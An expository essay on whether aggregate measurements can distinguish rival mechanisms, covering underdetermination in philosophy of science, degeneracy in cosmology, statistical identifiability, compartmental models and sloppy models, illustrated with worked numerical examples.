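# Can aggregate observables distinguish between rival mechanisms? Degeneracy in model inference, from particle physics to AI benchmarks

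## What an aggregate observable is and how tuning hides a mechanism

An aggregate observable is a measured quantity, such as a total, rate, ratio or mean, that combines many underlying events and doesn't keep the separate events. Examples include a hospital's monthly death rate, the number of deuterons (nuclei of one proton and one neutron) that come out of collisions in a particle accelerator, and an AI system's benchmark score, which is its average result over a fixed set of test items. Researchers usually also want to know the mechanism, meaning the process that produces the observable, in enough detail to say what would change if a part of it changed.

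A total seldom identifies a single mechanism. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The numbers of apples *a* and oranges *b* must satisfy *a* + 2*b* = 10. If the shopper bought at least one of each, there are four possible combinations: eight apples and one orange, six and two, four and three, or two and four. The total rules out six oranges, which would cost $12 by themselves, but it doesn't show which of the four combinations the shopper bought.

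Physicists call it degeneracy when different models, or different parameter values, predict the same observable. Two models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same distribution of data under a given kind of measurement. Equivalence therefore depends on the measurement. The four baskets are equivalent for anyone who sees only the total, but anyone who opens the bag can tell them apart.

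### Why a good fit can be weak evidence

The prices in the shopper's puzzle are known, but most scientific models contain free parameters, numbers that the theory leaves open and that researchers have to determine from the data. Tuning means adjusting those numbers until the model's predictions match the measurements.

Suppose a customer pays $10 for five oranges that weigh one kilogram in total, and does not know whether the shop charges by the piece or by weight. If it charges by the piece, the bill is a price *p* times the number of oranges, and a *p* of $2 fits exactly. If it charges by weight, the bill is a price *q* times the weight, and a *q* of $10 per kilogram also fits exactly. Neither fit is evidence for its account, because each account could have been tuned to match any bill. Had the customer paid $7, a *p* of $1.40 and a *q* of $7 per kilogram would have fit just as well. Buying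 ten oranges of the same size would not distinguish the accounts, because the oranges would weigh two kilograms and both accounts would predict $20. Buying five larger oranges that weigh 1.5 kilograms would distinguish them, because the piece-count account predicts $10 and the weight account predicts $15.

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler made the general case against taking a close fit as support for a theory with free parameters. A reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those outcomes, and whether the theory could have fitted any plausible result. With a single bill, the piece-count account does badly on all three criteria, because it could have matched any bill.

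Fitting can still be informative. If one value of *p* matches thirty bills for fruit of many different sizes, the first bill sets *p* and the other twenty-nine are tests that the account could have failed. How informative a fit is depends on how much variation relevant to the mechanism is left in the data after tuning.

That is also why it matters whether a prediction came before or after the data. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates a result if its makers already knew the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. This view is still disputed, and timing alone cannot make the difference. Astronomers had known for decades that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun moves forward faster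 than Newton's theory allows. General relativity later gave the right amount, with no constant that could be adjusted to produce it, and commentators count this among the theory's best evidence.

For such reasons, many philosophers moved from novelty in time to what *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, calls use-novelty, under which evidence counts as predicted if the scientist did not use knowledge of it to construct the theory. By this standard, a measurement used to set a constant in a model cannot also test that model. Outsiders often cannot tell what a modeller knew or used, but they can easily check the date of a forecast. The main advantage of recording a prediction before the measurement is that it removes this doubt.

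### Duhem's bundles and Quine's web

The French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem gave the problem its classic form in 1906. He pointed out that a hypothesis implies nothing observable by itself. To get a prediction from it, a physicist has to add assumptions about the instruments and surroundings, along with a good deal of other theory. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that some part of this combination is wrong, but not which part.

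Duhem's own example was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that light travels slower in water, as the wave theory predicted. Duhem argued that this result counted against the system of particle optics as a whole, and that physicists could have kept the particles and revised the rest of the system to agree with it.

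In astronomy, such repairs have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same repair for Mercury by proposing a planet named Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Astronomers could not have determined from the two failed predictions alone that a missing planet caused one and a flawed law of gravity caused the other.

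Duhem had a further objection to the idea of a decisive experiment. Even if all the supporting assumptions are sound and a result refutes one of two rivals, the other is still not proved, because a physicist can never be sure of having listed every possibility. Light was a good example, since twentieth-century physics ended up with an account that was neither of the two.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine took the argument much further in his 1951 paper *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. He pictured all of a person's beliefs as one web that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and then sees none, can drop the belief or decide that this is a different street, that the houses only look unlike brick, or that the sight is a hallucination. Quine thought that even the laws of logic could in principle be revised. According to the chapter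 *Underdetermination in Science*, Duhem argued from cases in physics, where theories are highly mathematical and measurements imprecise, while Quine relied on general considerations about knowledge and language that apply to every subject.

The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that Quine and his followers had shown only what people *could* go on believing, not that all the options are equally reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this objection as fair against many who drew sweeping conclusions from Quine, but not decisive against Quine himself, who held that the standards of good reasoning are also part of the web of belief. Laudan's distinction is more useful than Quine's position for judging a particular scientific model. A worked-out rival that fits the same total with an ordinary value of its constant is a reason to doubt the model, but the mere possibility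 of a rival is not.

The encyclopedia also separates two problems that Duhem and Quine tended to conflate. Holist underdetermination is the difficulty of knowing which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Contrastive underdetermination is the possibility that the same successful results support several theories equally well. Tuning mostly creates the contrastive kind, but each kind can add to the other, because a modeller can also adjust assumptions about a detector or a background process to restore a fit.

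### Transient and permanent underdetermination

How much underdetermination matters depends on how long it lasts. It is transient if present data do not settle the choice between rival explanations but later data would. Before the cholera bacterium was discovered, physicians could defend the view that people caught the disease by breathing in decomposing matter or the view that it passed from person to person. On one historian's reading, the data of the time did not decide between them. Underdetermination is permanent if no data could ever settle the choice.

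The standard example of the permanent kind is Newtonian mechanics, which makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Many philosophers find the example unimpressive. The philosopher Kyle Stanford responds that the absolute velocity is an idle addition, and that a sensible Newtonian takes no position on it.

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin added two reasons to be cautious about claims that two theories are permanently equivalent. First, new instruments change what people can observe, so a judgement of equivalence holds only relative to the state of science at the time. Second, theories that make identical predictions can differ in how well supported they are. For example, the theory that God made the Earth in 4004 BCE, with fossils that already looked much older, can match every prediction of geology, but hardly anyone considers it equally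 credible.

Stanford worries about an intermediate possibility. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their data supported as well as the theory they accepted. If that pattern continues, scientists may keep facing the same predicament even if each case is temporary.

### A claimed permanent case in cosmology

Convincing examples of permanent underdetermination are scarce, so a recent claim about cosmology is of some interest. In *Navigating Permanent Underdetermination in Dark Energy and Inflationary Cosmology*, Wolf and Read (2026) develop an argument that Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025) made more broadly in *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*. The argument concerns inflation, a burst of nearly exponential expansion that most cosmologists place in the first fraction of a second, and dark energy, the unknown component that drives today's accelerating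 expansion and makes up about 70% of the universe's energy.

The simplest models of both use a scalar field φ, a quantity with a single value at each point in space, together with a potential *V*(φ), which gives the energy stored in the field at each value. The shape of *V* is the mechanism. Cosmologists have no direct way to measure it. For dark energy they measure distances, infer the history of the expansion, and commonly compress the result into two numbers:

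*w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

Here *w* is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, and *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. The present value of *w* is *w*₀, and *w*ₐ describes how *w* has changed. A cosmological constant, which is dark energy whose density never changes, has *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0. For inflation, the two main numbers are *r*, the relative strength of primordial gravitational waves, and *n*ₛ, which describes how the strength of the early density ripples varies with their scale.

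Many different potentials lead to nearly the same pair of numbers. Two well-known dark energy models are a simple "hilltop" model, with potential *V*₀ − ½*m*²φ², and the pseudo-Nambu–Goldstone boson model, which comes from particle theory and has potential *M*⁴[1 + cos(φ/*f*)]. Near the top of the hill, the second potential expands to 2*M*⁴ − (*M*⁴/2*f*²)φ² plus smaller terms, so choosing *V*₀ = 2*M*⁴ and *m*² = *M*⁴/*f*² makes the two agree apart from the smaller terms. Dark energy has come to dominate only recently and *w* has stayed close to −1, so the field has rolled only a short way and those terms have had little effect.

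The hilltop potential eventually drops below zero and the universe collapses, whereas the cosine potential has a minimum, so the field settles into oscillation around it and the acceleration ends without a collapse.

Wolf and Read use "permanent" in a sense they take from the philosopher J. Brian Pitts. It means that the rivals' predictions differ but can come arbitrarily close, whereas "strong" means that they are exactly equal. Photon mass is an example of the permanent kind. A theory with a massless photon makes different predictions from one in which the photon has an extremely small mass, yet any experiment that finds no mass is compatible with a mass too small for it to detect. Because the predictions differ, nobody can dismiss the rivals as one theory in two notations, which is the usual objection to examples of exact equivalence.

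Their argument does not depend on the latest observations. The DESI survey, which maps galaxies to trace the expansion of the universe, has reported signs that dark energy changes over time. Wolf and Read put the significance at 4σ but call the picture unsettled. If those signs fade, all the models can imitate a constant, and if they hold, the constant is ruled out but many models of changing dark energy remain.

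The weaker part of the argument is the step from "these observables cannot settle the question" to "nothing ever will". Wolf and Read think it almost certain that the same few observables will remain the only informative ones. Other conceivable signals are much fainter and so far undetected, and finding one, such as a new long-range force, would push cosmologists towards more complicated models with even more parameters to tune. They allow an exception for an unforeseen revolution in what cosmologists can observe. Their claim of permanence is therefore a well-argued forecast about future instruments but falls short of a proof, and Laudan and Leplin's caution applies to it directly.

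Wolf and Read go on to examine three ways out:

- One can favour a single model for reasons other than fit. For inflation the natural candidate is the Higgs field, the only fundamental scalar field that experiments have confirmed. In its standard form it fails badly, producing density ripples many orders of magnitude too strong. With an extra coupling to the curvature of spacetime, which quantum corrections generally produce anyway, it fits current data and predicts *r* of about 0.01. If observers found that value, other models could match it too, but the Higgs would need the least new physics.
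- One can build a larger theory that contains all the rivals. Cosmologists have such a theory for inflation and find it useful for surveying what they might observe. Wolf and Read judge that it does not solve the problem, since it amounts to little more than all the models together with their parameters left open.
- One can keep only what the rivals share. For the simplest dark energy models this is *V*₀ ± ½*m*²φ², an energy scale and a mass, and Wolf and Read argue that cosmologists lose little by working with that alone. The approach fails for inflation, which has run its full course, so that a model must also explain how it ended. Nor does it reach rivals outside this family, such as modified theories of gravity.

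If we keep only the shared part, we can't tell whether the universe will collapse, because that part describes only the short stretch of the potential that the field has already crossed.

### Three questions about any degeneracy

A degeneracy can be exact or only practical. With oranges of one size it is exact, because no number of bills would separate the two accounts of the till. In other cases the rivals' predictions differ, but the data are too few or too noisy to show it. For many models, mathematicians can use a formal test of identifiability to tell which kind it is before anyone collects data.

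Finding a measurement that would break the degeneracy is often the hard part of the research. In the fruit example, one bag of larger oranges would help more than a thousand more bills for the same fruit.

Whether the mechanism matters depends on what one wants to predict. A customer who always buys oranges of the same size can budget correctly with either account. But if the shop charges by weight, a customer who relies on the piece-count account and switches to larger oranges will expect to pay $10 and be charged $15.

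## When two models can never be told apart by a given measurement

A model with free parameters makes a prediction for each setting of those parameters. When the data are noisy, the prediction is a probability distribution over possible data. The model is identifiable if different settings always give different distributions, meaning that the map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one. If two settings give the same distribution, no amount of data of that kind can distinguish them, because even unlimited data can reveal only the distribution.

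Suppose the fruit shop charges a price *p* for each orange plus a price *q* for each kilogram, and every orange weighs 200 grams. A bill for *n* oranges is then *n*(*p* + 0.2*q*). If five oranges cost $10, *p* + 0.2*q* must be $2, but *p* could be $2 with *q* at zero, or $1 with *q* at $5. Only the combination *p* + 0.2*q* is identifiable, not the two prices separately. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, define this weaker property by calling a function of the parameters identifiable if all observationally equivalent settings give it the same value.

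### From data to distribution to mechanism

Much of this theory comes from economists, who wanted to know how buyers and sellers each behave but could observe only the prices and quantities that resulted from both. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided the inference into two steps. The first infers the probability distribution behind the observations, and the second uses that distribution to infer the equations that describe behaviour. More observations of the same kind help only with the first step.

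A year later, Koopmans and Reiersol's *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950) stated the problem in general form. They used "structure" for one fully specified mechanism, made up of a distribution for the hidden variables and the relations that connect them to the observed ones. A model, in their terms, is the set of structures that a researcher considers possible. It identifies a feature of a structure if every observationally equivalent structure in the set shares that feature. Koopmans and Reiersol wrote of the observed variables' distribution that "Anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference."

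Koopmans and Reiersol's opening example is a straight line, *y* = α + β*x*, where a researcher measures both *x* and *y* with normally distributed errors that may be correlated. If the true values of *x* also follow a normal distribution, so do the measured pairs, and five numbers describe their distribution completely: two means, two variances and a covariance. They showed that any slope β can reproduce those five numbers, as long as the true *x* varies little enough and the errors account for the remaining variance and covariance.

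If the true *x* does not follow a normal distribution, the slope becomes identifiable. The measured pairs then have features, such as skewness, that normal errors do not contribute to, and the ratio of two such features equals β. So the same model and instruments can determine the slope in one population but not in another. A researcher can find out which case applies by testing whether the measured pairs are normally distributed.

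### The rank test

Proving that a map is one-to-one over all parameter settings is often difficult. It is easier to check whether a small change in the parameters could leave every prediction unchanged. This check uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters, with one row per prediction and one column per parameter. If the Jacobian has full column rank, every small change in the parameters alters some prediction.

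In the fruit shop, the bills for five and ten oranges are 5*p* + *q* and 10*p* + 2*q*, so the rows of the Jacobian are (5, 1) and (10, 2). The second row is twice the first, so the rank is one instead of two. Lowering *p* by $1 and raising *q* by $5 leaves both bills unchanged. If the customer instead buys five oranges and then five larger ones that weigh 1.5 kilograms in total, the rows are (5, 1) and (5, 1.5). The rank is now two, so the two bills determine both prices.

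For noisy data, statisticians use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution of the data is to small changes in the parameters. If *f* is the probability density of the data, the entry for parameters θᵢ and θⱼ is the expected value of (∂ ln *f*/∂θᵢ)(∂ ln *f*/∂θⱼ). When each measurement has independent normal noise of variance σ², this matrix is *J*ᵀ*J*/σ², where *J* is the Jacobian, so it has the same rank as *J*.

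Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that, under weak conditions, parameters are locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular (has full rank). "Locally" means that no other setting in some neighbourhood gives the same distribution. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) explains that if the matrix is singular, its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the directions in which the parameters can move without changing the distribution, at least nearby. In the shop example, this is the trade of $1 on *p* for $5 on *q*.

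The test says nothing about settings that lie further away. Suppose a patient swallows one unit of a drug. A fraction *F* gets into the blood, at an absorption rate *k*ₐ, and the body eliminates it at a rate *k*ₑ. The amount in the blood after *t* hours is

*F* *k*ₐ/(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ) × [exp(−*k*ₑ*t*) − exp(−*k*ₐ*t*)]

With *k*ₐ = 2, *k*ₑ = 1 and *F* = 0.4, this is 0.8[exp(−*t*) − exp(−2*t*)]. Swapping the two rates and doubling *F* to 0.8 gives the same curve. The Jacobian has full rank at both settings, and each is the only solution in its own neighbourhood. A physician with a perfect record of the drug in the patient's blood still could not tell whether 40% or 80% of the dose had reached it. Injecting a known dose into a vein would reveal *k*ₑ and show which setting is correct. Sometimes one setting can be ruled out without another measurement. If the first fit had given an *F* of 0.6, the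 fit with the rates swapped would require 120% of the dose to reach the blood, which is impossible.

A model can also fail the rank test even though its parameters are unique. If *k*ₐ and *k*ₑ are equal, swapping them changes nothing, so the two solutions merge into one and the Jacobian loses rank. Rothenberg's theorem excludes such points by requiring the rank to stay constant in the surrounding region. Dufour and Hsiao note that with finite data, an estimate at such a point still behaves much as if the parameter were unidentifiable.

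Global guarantees need stronger assumptions. According to *Rothenberg (1971)*, a set of notes on the paper, one sufficient condition is that each parameter equals the expected value of some known function of the data. Another is that the distribution belongs to the exponential family, which includes many standard distributions, and the information matrix is nonsingular throughout a convex region containing all the permitted parameter values. Most nonlinear models meet neither condition, so researchers often have only the local result. In *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models*, Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014) derived a comparable local result for models whose unknowns are whole functions.

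### Two identifiable models with one curve

Choosing between two forms of a model is a separate problem from determining the parameters of one form. *Graph-based sufficient conditions for indistinguishability of linear compartmental models* (2023) calls two models indistinguishable if, for any choice of parameters in either one, some choice in the other yields the same dynamics. Two models can both be identifiable and still be indistinguishable from each other.

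One example comes from compartmental models, which physiologists and pharmacologists use to describe how a substance moves between, say, the blood and the tissues. Each compartment is well mixed, and the substance leaves it at a rate proportional to the amount inside. Suppose a unit dose enters compartment 1 at time zero, the substance moves back and forth between compartments 1 and 2, and a researcher measures the amount in compartment 1 perfectly and at all times. The rate constants are *k*₁₂ from compartment 1 to compartment 2, *k*₂₁ for the return, and *k*₁₀ and *k*₂₀ for permanent loss from compartments 1 and 2.

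In model A, the substance leaves the system only from compartment 1. The amounts *x*₁ and *x*₂ obey

d*x*₁/d*t* = −(*k*₁₂ + *k*₁₀)*x*₁ + *k*₂₁*x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = *k*₁₂*x*₁ − *k*₂₁*x*₂

The Laplace transform makes these equations easy to solve. It replaces each function of time with a function of a new variable *s*, and turns differentiation into multiplication by *s*, minus the starting value. If two of these curves have the same transform, they are the same curve. The second equation gives *X*₂ = *k*₁₂*X*₁/(*s* + *k*₂₁), where capitals stand for transforms, and putting this into the first gives

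*X*₁ = (*s* + *k*₂₁) / [*s*² + (*k*₁₂ + *k*₂₁ + *k*₁₀)*s* + *k*₁₀*k*₂₁]

In model B, the substance leaves only from compartment 2, and the same steps give

*X*₁ = (*s* + *k*₂₁ + *k*₂₀) / [*s*² + (*k*₁₂ + *k*₂₁ + *k*₂₀)*s* + *k*₁₂*k*₂₀]

Suppose model A has *k*₁₂ = 1, *k*₂₁ = 2 and *k*₁₀ = 1, and model B has *k*₁₂ = 2, *k*₂₁ = 1 and *k*₂₀ = 1, all per hour. Both transforms become (*s* + 2)/(*s*² + 4*s* + 2), so the amount in compartment 1 is ½exp(−0.586*t*) + ½exp(−3.414*t*) in both models.

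Each model is identifiable by itself. The curve gives three numbers, the 2 in the numerator and the 4 and the 2 in the denominator. A researcher who assumes model A reads *k*₂₁ = 2 from the numerator, then calculates *k*₁₀ = 2/2 = 1 and *k*₁₂ = 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. A researcher who assumes model B calculates *k*₁₂ = 4 − 2 = 2, then *k*₂₀ = 2/2 = 1 and *k*₂₁ = 2 − 1 = 1. Either researcher would get a perfect fit and a single exact value for every rate, with no sign that the substance might be leaving from the other compartment.

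The match does not depend on convenient numbers. If *a* stands for the rates in model A and *b* for those in model B, the two curves agree whenever

*b*₁₂ = *a*₁₂ + *a*₁₀

*b*₂₁ = *a*₁₂*a*₂₁/(*a*₁₂ + *a*₁₀)

*b*₂₀ = *a*₁₀*a*₂₁/(*a*₁₂ + *a*₁₀)

Positive rates in A always give positive rates in B, so B can match any curve that A can produce. A can also match any curve that B can produce, with rates *a*₂₁ = *b*₂₁ + *b*₂₀, *a*₁₂ = *b*₁₂*b*₂₁/(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₀) and *a*₁₀ = *b*₁₂*b*₂₀/(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₀), which are positive whenever B's rates are. Hence no curve from compartment 1 could distinguish the two models.

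Compartment 2 is different. Its transform is *k*₁₂ divided by the shared denominator, which is 1/(*s*² + 4*s* + 2) in model A and 2/(*s*² + 4*s* + 2) in model B. At every moment after the dose, compartment 2 holds twice as much in B as in A. After one hour the dose is in these places:

| Share of the dose after one hour | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In compartment 1 | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| In compartment 2 | 18.5% | 37.0% |
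| Lost from the system | 52.0% | 33.5% |

One sufficiently accurate measurement of compartment 2 distinguishes the two models, because the curve from compartment 1 has already fixed the rates within each model and left no parameters to adjust. If the researcher can't reach compartment 2, collecting what has left the system would work equally well.

### When finer records do not help

More detail doesn't always break a degeneracy, because sometimes the detail is as ambiguous as the total. Suppose that in one year half the workers in a factory have no accidents, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. Some workers may be more prone to accidents than others, with each worker's rate constant over time and the rates distributed exponentially across the workforce with a mean of one accident a year. Or all workers may start out alike and each accident may make another more likely, so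 that a worker with *n* accidents after *t* years has a current rate of (1 + *n*)/(1 + *t*).

Both accounts give exactly these fractions. Recording the date of every accident would not help to distinguish them, because workers with *n* accidents after *t* years have an average rate of (1 + *n*)/(1 + *t*) under the proneness account, the same rate as under the other account. The two accounts therefore assign the same probability to every possible accident history.

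The employer could separate the two accounts by shielding a random group of workers from all accidents for a few months and then returning them to normal work. Their later accident rate would be lower than their colleagues' only if accidents lead to more accidents. The difference also matters for policy, since moving accident-prone workers to safer jobs would reduce accidents if workers differ in proneness from the start, but would achieve little if accidents lead to more accidents.

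### Partial identification and questions with one answer

A degeneracy rarely leaves everything open. Suppose the substance can leave from both compartments. There are now four unknown rates and still only three numbers in the curve, so the Jacobian cannot have full rank. Working through the algebra for the curve above, every setting that fits has

*k*₂₁ = 2/*k*₁₂, *k*₁₀ = 2 − *k*₁₂, *k*₂₀ = 2 − 2/*k*₁₂

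Since rates can't be negative, *k*₁₂ must lie between 1 and 2. Models A and B are at opposite ends of this range. *k*₁₀ and *k*₂₀ each lie between 0 and 1. Compartment 2 holds between 18.5% and 37.0% of the dose after one hour, and measuring that amount would determine *k*₁₂ and, with it, the other three rates.

Econometricians call this partial or set identification, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow the answer to a set of possible values but not to a single one. Charles Manski did much to develop the approach, which suits problems such as missing data. If 80% of people answer a survey and 60% of those who answer say yes, then 48% of the whole sample said yes and the answers of another 20% are unknown, so the true share in the sample is between 48% and 68%. A larger survey with the same response rate would estimate those limits more precisely but would not bring them closer together.

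When a measurement allows any value of a parameter, adding an assumption can limit the range. In the straight-line example, Koopmans and Reiersol allowed the two measurement errors to be correlated, and any slope was possible. Suppose instead that the errors are independent, both measured variables have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. The covariance then comes only from the true *x*, so the slope β times the variance of *x* equals 1. The variance of *x* cannot exceed 2, so β is at least 0.5. The variance of the true *y* equals β and cannot exceed 2 either, so the slope is between 0.5 and 2.

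A physician who wants to know how much of a drug will be in compartment 1 after a second dose does not need to choose between models A and B. The equations are linear, so the curve after one dose into compartment 1 determines the curve after any series of such doses, and every model that fits that first curve predicts the same amount. But the models disagree about what happens if disease blocks the loss from compartment 1. In model A the drug stays in the body indefinitely, while in model B nothing changes.

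*Position* (McCormick, 2026), a paper about scientists who use machine learning to look for mechanisms in observational data, defines when a mechanistic query is identified. A mechanistic query is a concrete question about the process that generates the data, such as what an intervention would do or which hidden factor explains a pattern. If *q*(*M*) is the answer under mechanism *M*, the identified set contains *q*(*M*) for every *M* compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions. The query is identified if this set has one member, so that all compatible mechanisms give the same answer. It is partially identified if the set is bounded or otherwise structured.

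McCormick also proves that a larger sample cannot settle a query on which two compatible mechanisms disagree. The data have the same distribution under both, so any method of analysis has the same chance of giving a particular answer whichever mechanism is true. Its chances of being right under each mechanism therefore add up to at most 100%, so for at least one of them it must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it uses.

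McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed a line with round yellow peas and a line with wrinkled green ones, then crossed the hybrids with each other. His theory of paired hereditary factors predicts round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. The same ratio follows from an account without heredity, in which two independent coin flips decide shape and colour, with round and yellow each coming up three times out of four. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant distinguishes the two accounts, because Mendel's theory then predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coin flips still give 9:3:3:1.

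In a simulation, McCormick trained small neural networks to predict the types of offspring, with 60 random seeds in each of two conditions. In one condition, the networks trained only on crosses between hybrids. In the other, they trained on several kinds of cross, each with a label. McCormick then tested both groups on a cross between a hybrid and a wrinkled green plant. Among the best-fitting networks in each condition, the average spread of the predicted probabilities was 0.095 without the extra crosses and 0.029 with them. The networks trained only on hybrid crosses predicted that almost half the offspring would be round and yellow, when the correct share was a quarter. This is more a demonstration than a hard test, because the other networks had trained on that same cross. But it does show that a group of models can predict their training data about equally well and still make different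 predictions about a new experiment.

McCormick argues that preferring the simplest of the surviving mechanisms is itself an identifying assumption, which researchers should state along with the alternatives it rules out. Simplicity would not distinguish models A and B in the compartment example, because they have the same number of compartments and the same number of rates.

### Identifiability belongs to the model and the measurement together

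*Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* separates models that are unidentifiable because they have redundant parameters from models that are unidentifiable because the data are too coarse, noisy or incomplete. Rewriting the model can remove redundant parameters, but if the data are the problem, researchers have to measure something else. *On Structural Identifiability* (1970), which introduced that term with compartmental models especially in mind, had already asked which experiments are needed to determine a system's internal connections uniquely.

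Researchers can also make a model identifiable by assumption, often without noticing. The compartment model with four rates is not identifiable, but setting *k*₂₀ to zero turns it into model A, which is. The measured curve does not justify that step, because setting *k*₁₀ to zero instead would have worked equally well. Koopmans and Reiersol held that researchers should choose a model based on prior knowledge, and perhaps simplicity, but never because it makes the interesting parameters identifiable.

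In *Joint State-and-Dynamics Inference for Galaxy Population Evolution on an Effective Manifold*, Takeuchi and Kano (2026) consider how to infer galaxy evolution from surveys, which record different galaxies at different epochs and never follow one galaxy through its life. Galaxies can grow, merge or drop out of the population under study, and different combinations of these processes can produce similar distributions of brightness or mass. Takeuchi and Kano call two models observationally equivalent for a given catalogue design if they predict the same density of recorded galaxies for every set of measured properties in every epoch surveyed.

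Keeping only the shape of the distribution makes the problem worse, because models that predict different numbers of galaxies can predict the same shape. Keeping the counts helps, since a merger turns two galaxies into one, but counts alone can't distinguish mergers from other losses or from galaxies the survey missed. Takeuchi and Kano recommend combining data from different epochs, keeping measurements of the same galaxy together, and adding observables that respond mainly to one process. They conclude that whether a model of galaxy evolution is identifiable depends on the whole setup, including what the survey is designed to record.

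## Finite and noisy data, and simulated tests where the answer is known

Even when a model passes the rank test, its parameters can be hard to measure because real data are finite and noisy. Practical identifiability means that the available data determine the parameters, or the choice between models, precisely enough to be useful.

Suppose the fruit shop, which charges *p* per piece plus *q* per kilogram, sells a customer one melon that weighs 1 kilogram and another that weighs 1.1. The bills are *p* + *q* and *p* + 1.1*q*, so the rows of the Jacobian are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). Its rank is two, so exact bills would determine both prices. If *p* is $2 and *q* is $1, the bills are $3.00 and $3.10. But if the customer remembers both as $3.05, an error of five cents in each, the calculation gives a *p* of $3.05 and a *q* of zero, as if the shop charged only by the piece.

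### The likelihood and its curvature

The likelihood is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under a model, treated as a function of the model's parameters. If every measurement has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant minus χ²/2, where χ² is the sum over all measurements of the squared gap between data and prediction, divided by σ². The best fit has the lowest χ², and the faster χ² rises away from it, the more firmly the data exclude other parameter values.

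The Fisher information matrix from the rank test also describes this curvature of the likelihood surface. Its entries are the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at the true parameter values, averaged over the data sets the noise could produce. For the melons it equals *J*ᵀ*J*/σ², where *J*ᵀ*J* has rows (2, 2.1) and (2.1, 2.21).

The eigenvalues of *J*ᵀ*J* add to 4.21 and multiply to 0.01, so they are about 4.21 and 0.0024. Along each eigenvector, the standard error is σ divided by the square root of the eigenvalue. The error is therefore 0.49σ for a combination close to the sum of the prices and about 20σ for one close to their difference. The difference is hard to measure because raising *p* by $1 and lowering *q* by 95 cents changes the bills by only 5 and 4.5 cents.

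The two bills determine one combination of the prices precisely, but each price separately is uncertain. Inverting the matrix gives standard errors of 14.9σ for *p* and 14.1σ for *q*. If the customer's memory of a bill is typically off by 10 cents, those errors are $1.49 and $1.41, as large as the prices. Yet the customer can predict the bill for a melon of 1.05 kilograms to within about 7 cents, because that bill is the average of the two remembered ones. For a melon of 3 kilograms, the error is $2.76.

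Buying a hundred such pairs of melons would reduce the error in *q* tenfold, to 14 cents. Replacing the 1.1-kilogram melon with a 2-kilogram one would give the same precision with a single pair.

### The profile likelihood

Estimating the uncertainty in *q* by varying *q* with *p* held at its best value gives far too narrow an interval, because *p* could have changed to compensate. With errors of 10 cents in the bills, χ² rises so steeply when *p* is fixed that the 95% interval for *q* is only 13 cents on either side of the best value.

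The profile likelihood allows for such compensation. The researcher fixes *q* at some value, finds the *p* that fits best given that *q*, and records the χ². Repeating this for many values of *q* gives a curve, and the values whose χ² is within 3.84 of the minimum form an approximate 95% interval. For the melons, the interval extends $2.77 on either side of the best fit. In a model with fifty parameters, the researcher refits the other forty-nine at each step.

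The shape of the profile also helps distinguish kinds of degeneracy. A completely flat profile points to an exact degeneracy, in which the other parameters can always compensate for changes in the profiled one. If the profile has a minimum but never rises above the threshold on one side, the parameter has a best-fit value but the data do not limit it in that direction.

The Fisher matrix can miss the second case because it describes the surface only close to one point. Suppose the body absorbs a drug at a rate *k*, so that the fraction absorbed after one hour is 1 − exp(−*k*), and a physician measures 0.99 with a standard error of 0.02. The best value of *k* is 4.6 per hour, and the curvature there gives a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 8.5. But if *k* were 0.7, the body would have absorbed only half the drug, which the measurement rules out. The likelihood itself excludes every value below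 3.0 and none above it, since absorption that finished in the first minute would also fit. Kent, Neumann and colleagues (2013) describe a related problem in *What Can We Learn from Global Sensitivity Analysis of Biochemical Systems?* In nonlinear models, a parameter's apparent influence can depend on the exact values used to calculate it, so they recommend examining a wider range.

### Sloppy models

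In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) studied 17 published models of processes such as cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism. Each model had from about ten to more than 200 parameters, most of which the models' makers had never systematically fitted or measured. Gutenkunst and colleagues treated the published values as the truth and calculated how changing the parameters would affect the simulated amount of each molecule over time.

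In every model, the eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many powers of ten, with no clear gap between parameter combinations that mattered and those that did not. In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. In those models, the region of nearly equal fit is more than a thousand times as long in its longest direction as in its shortest. Physicists call the long directions sloppy and the short ones stiff. A model is sloppy if its eigenvalues are spread in this way and the directions do not line up with single parameters.

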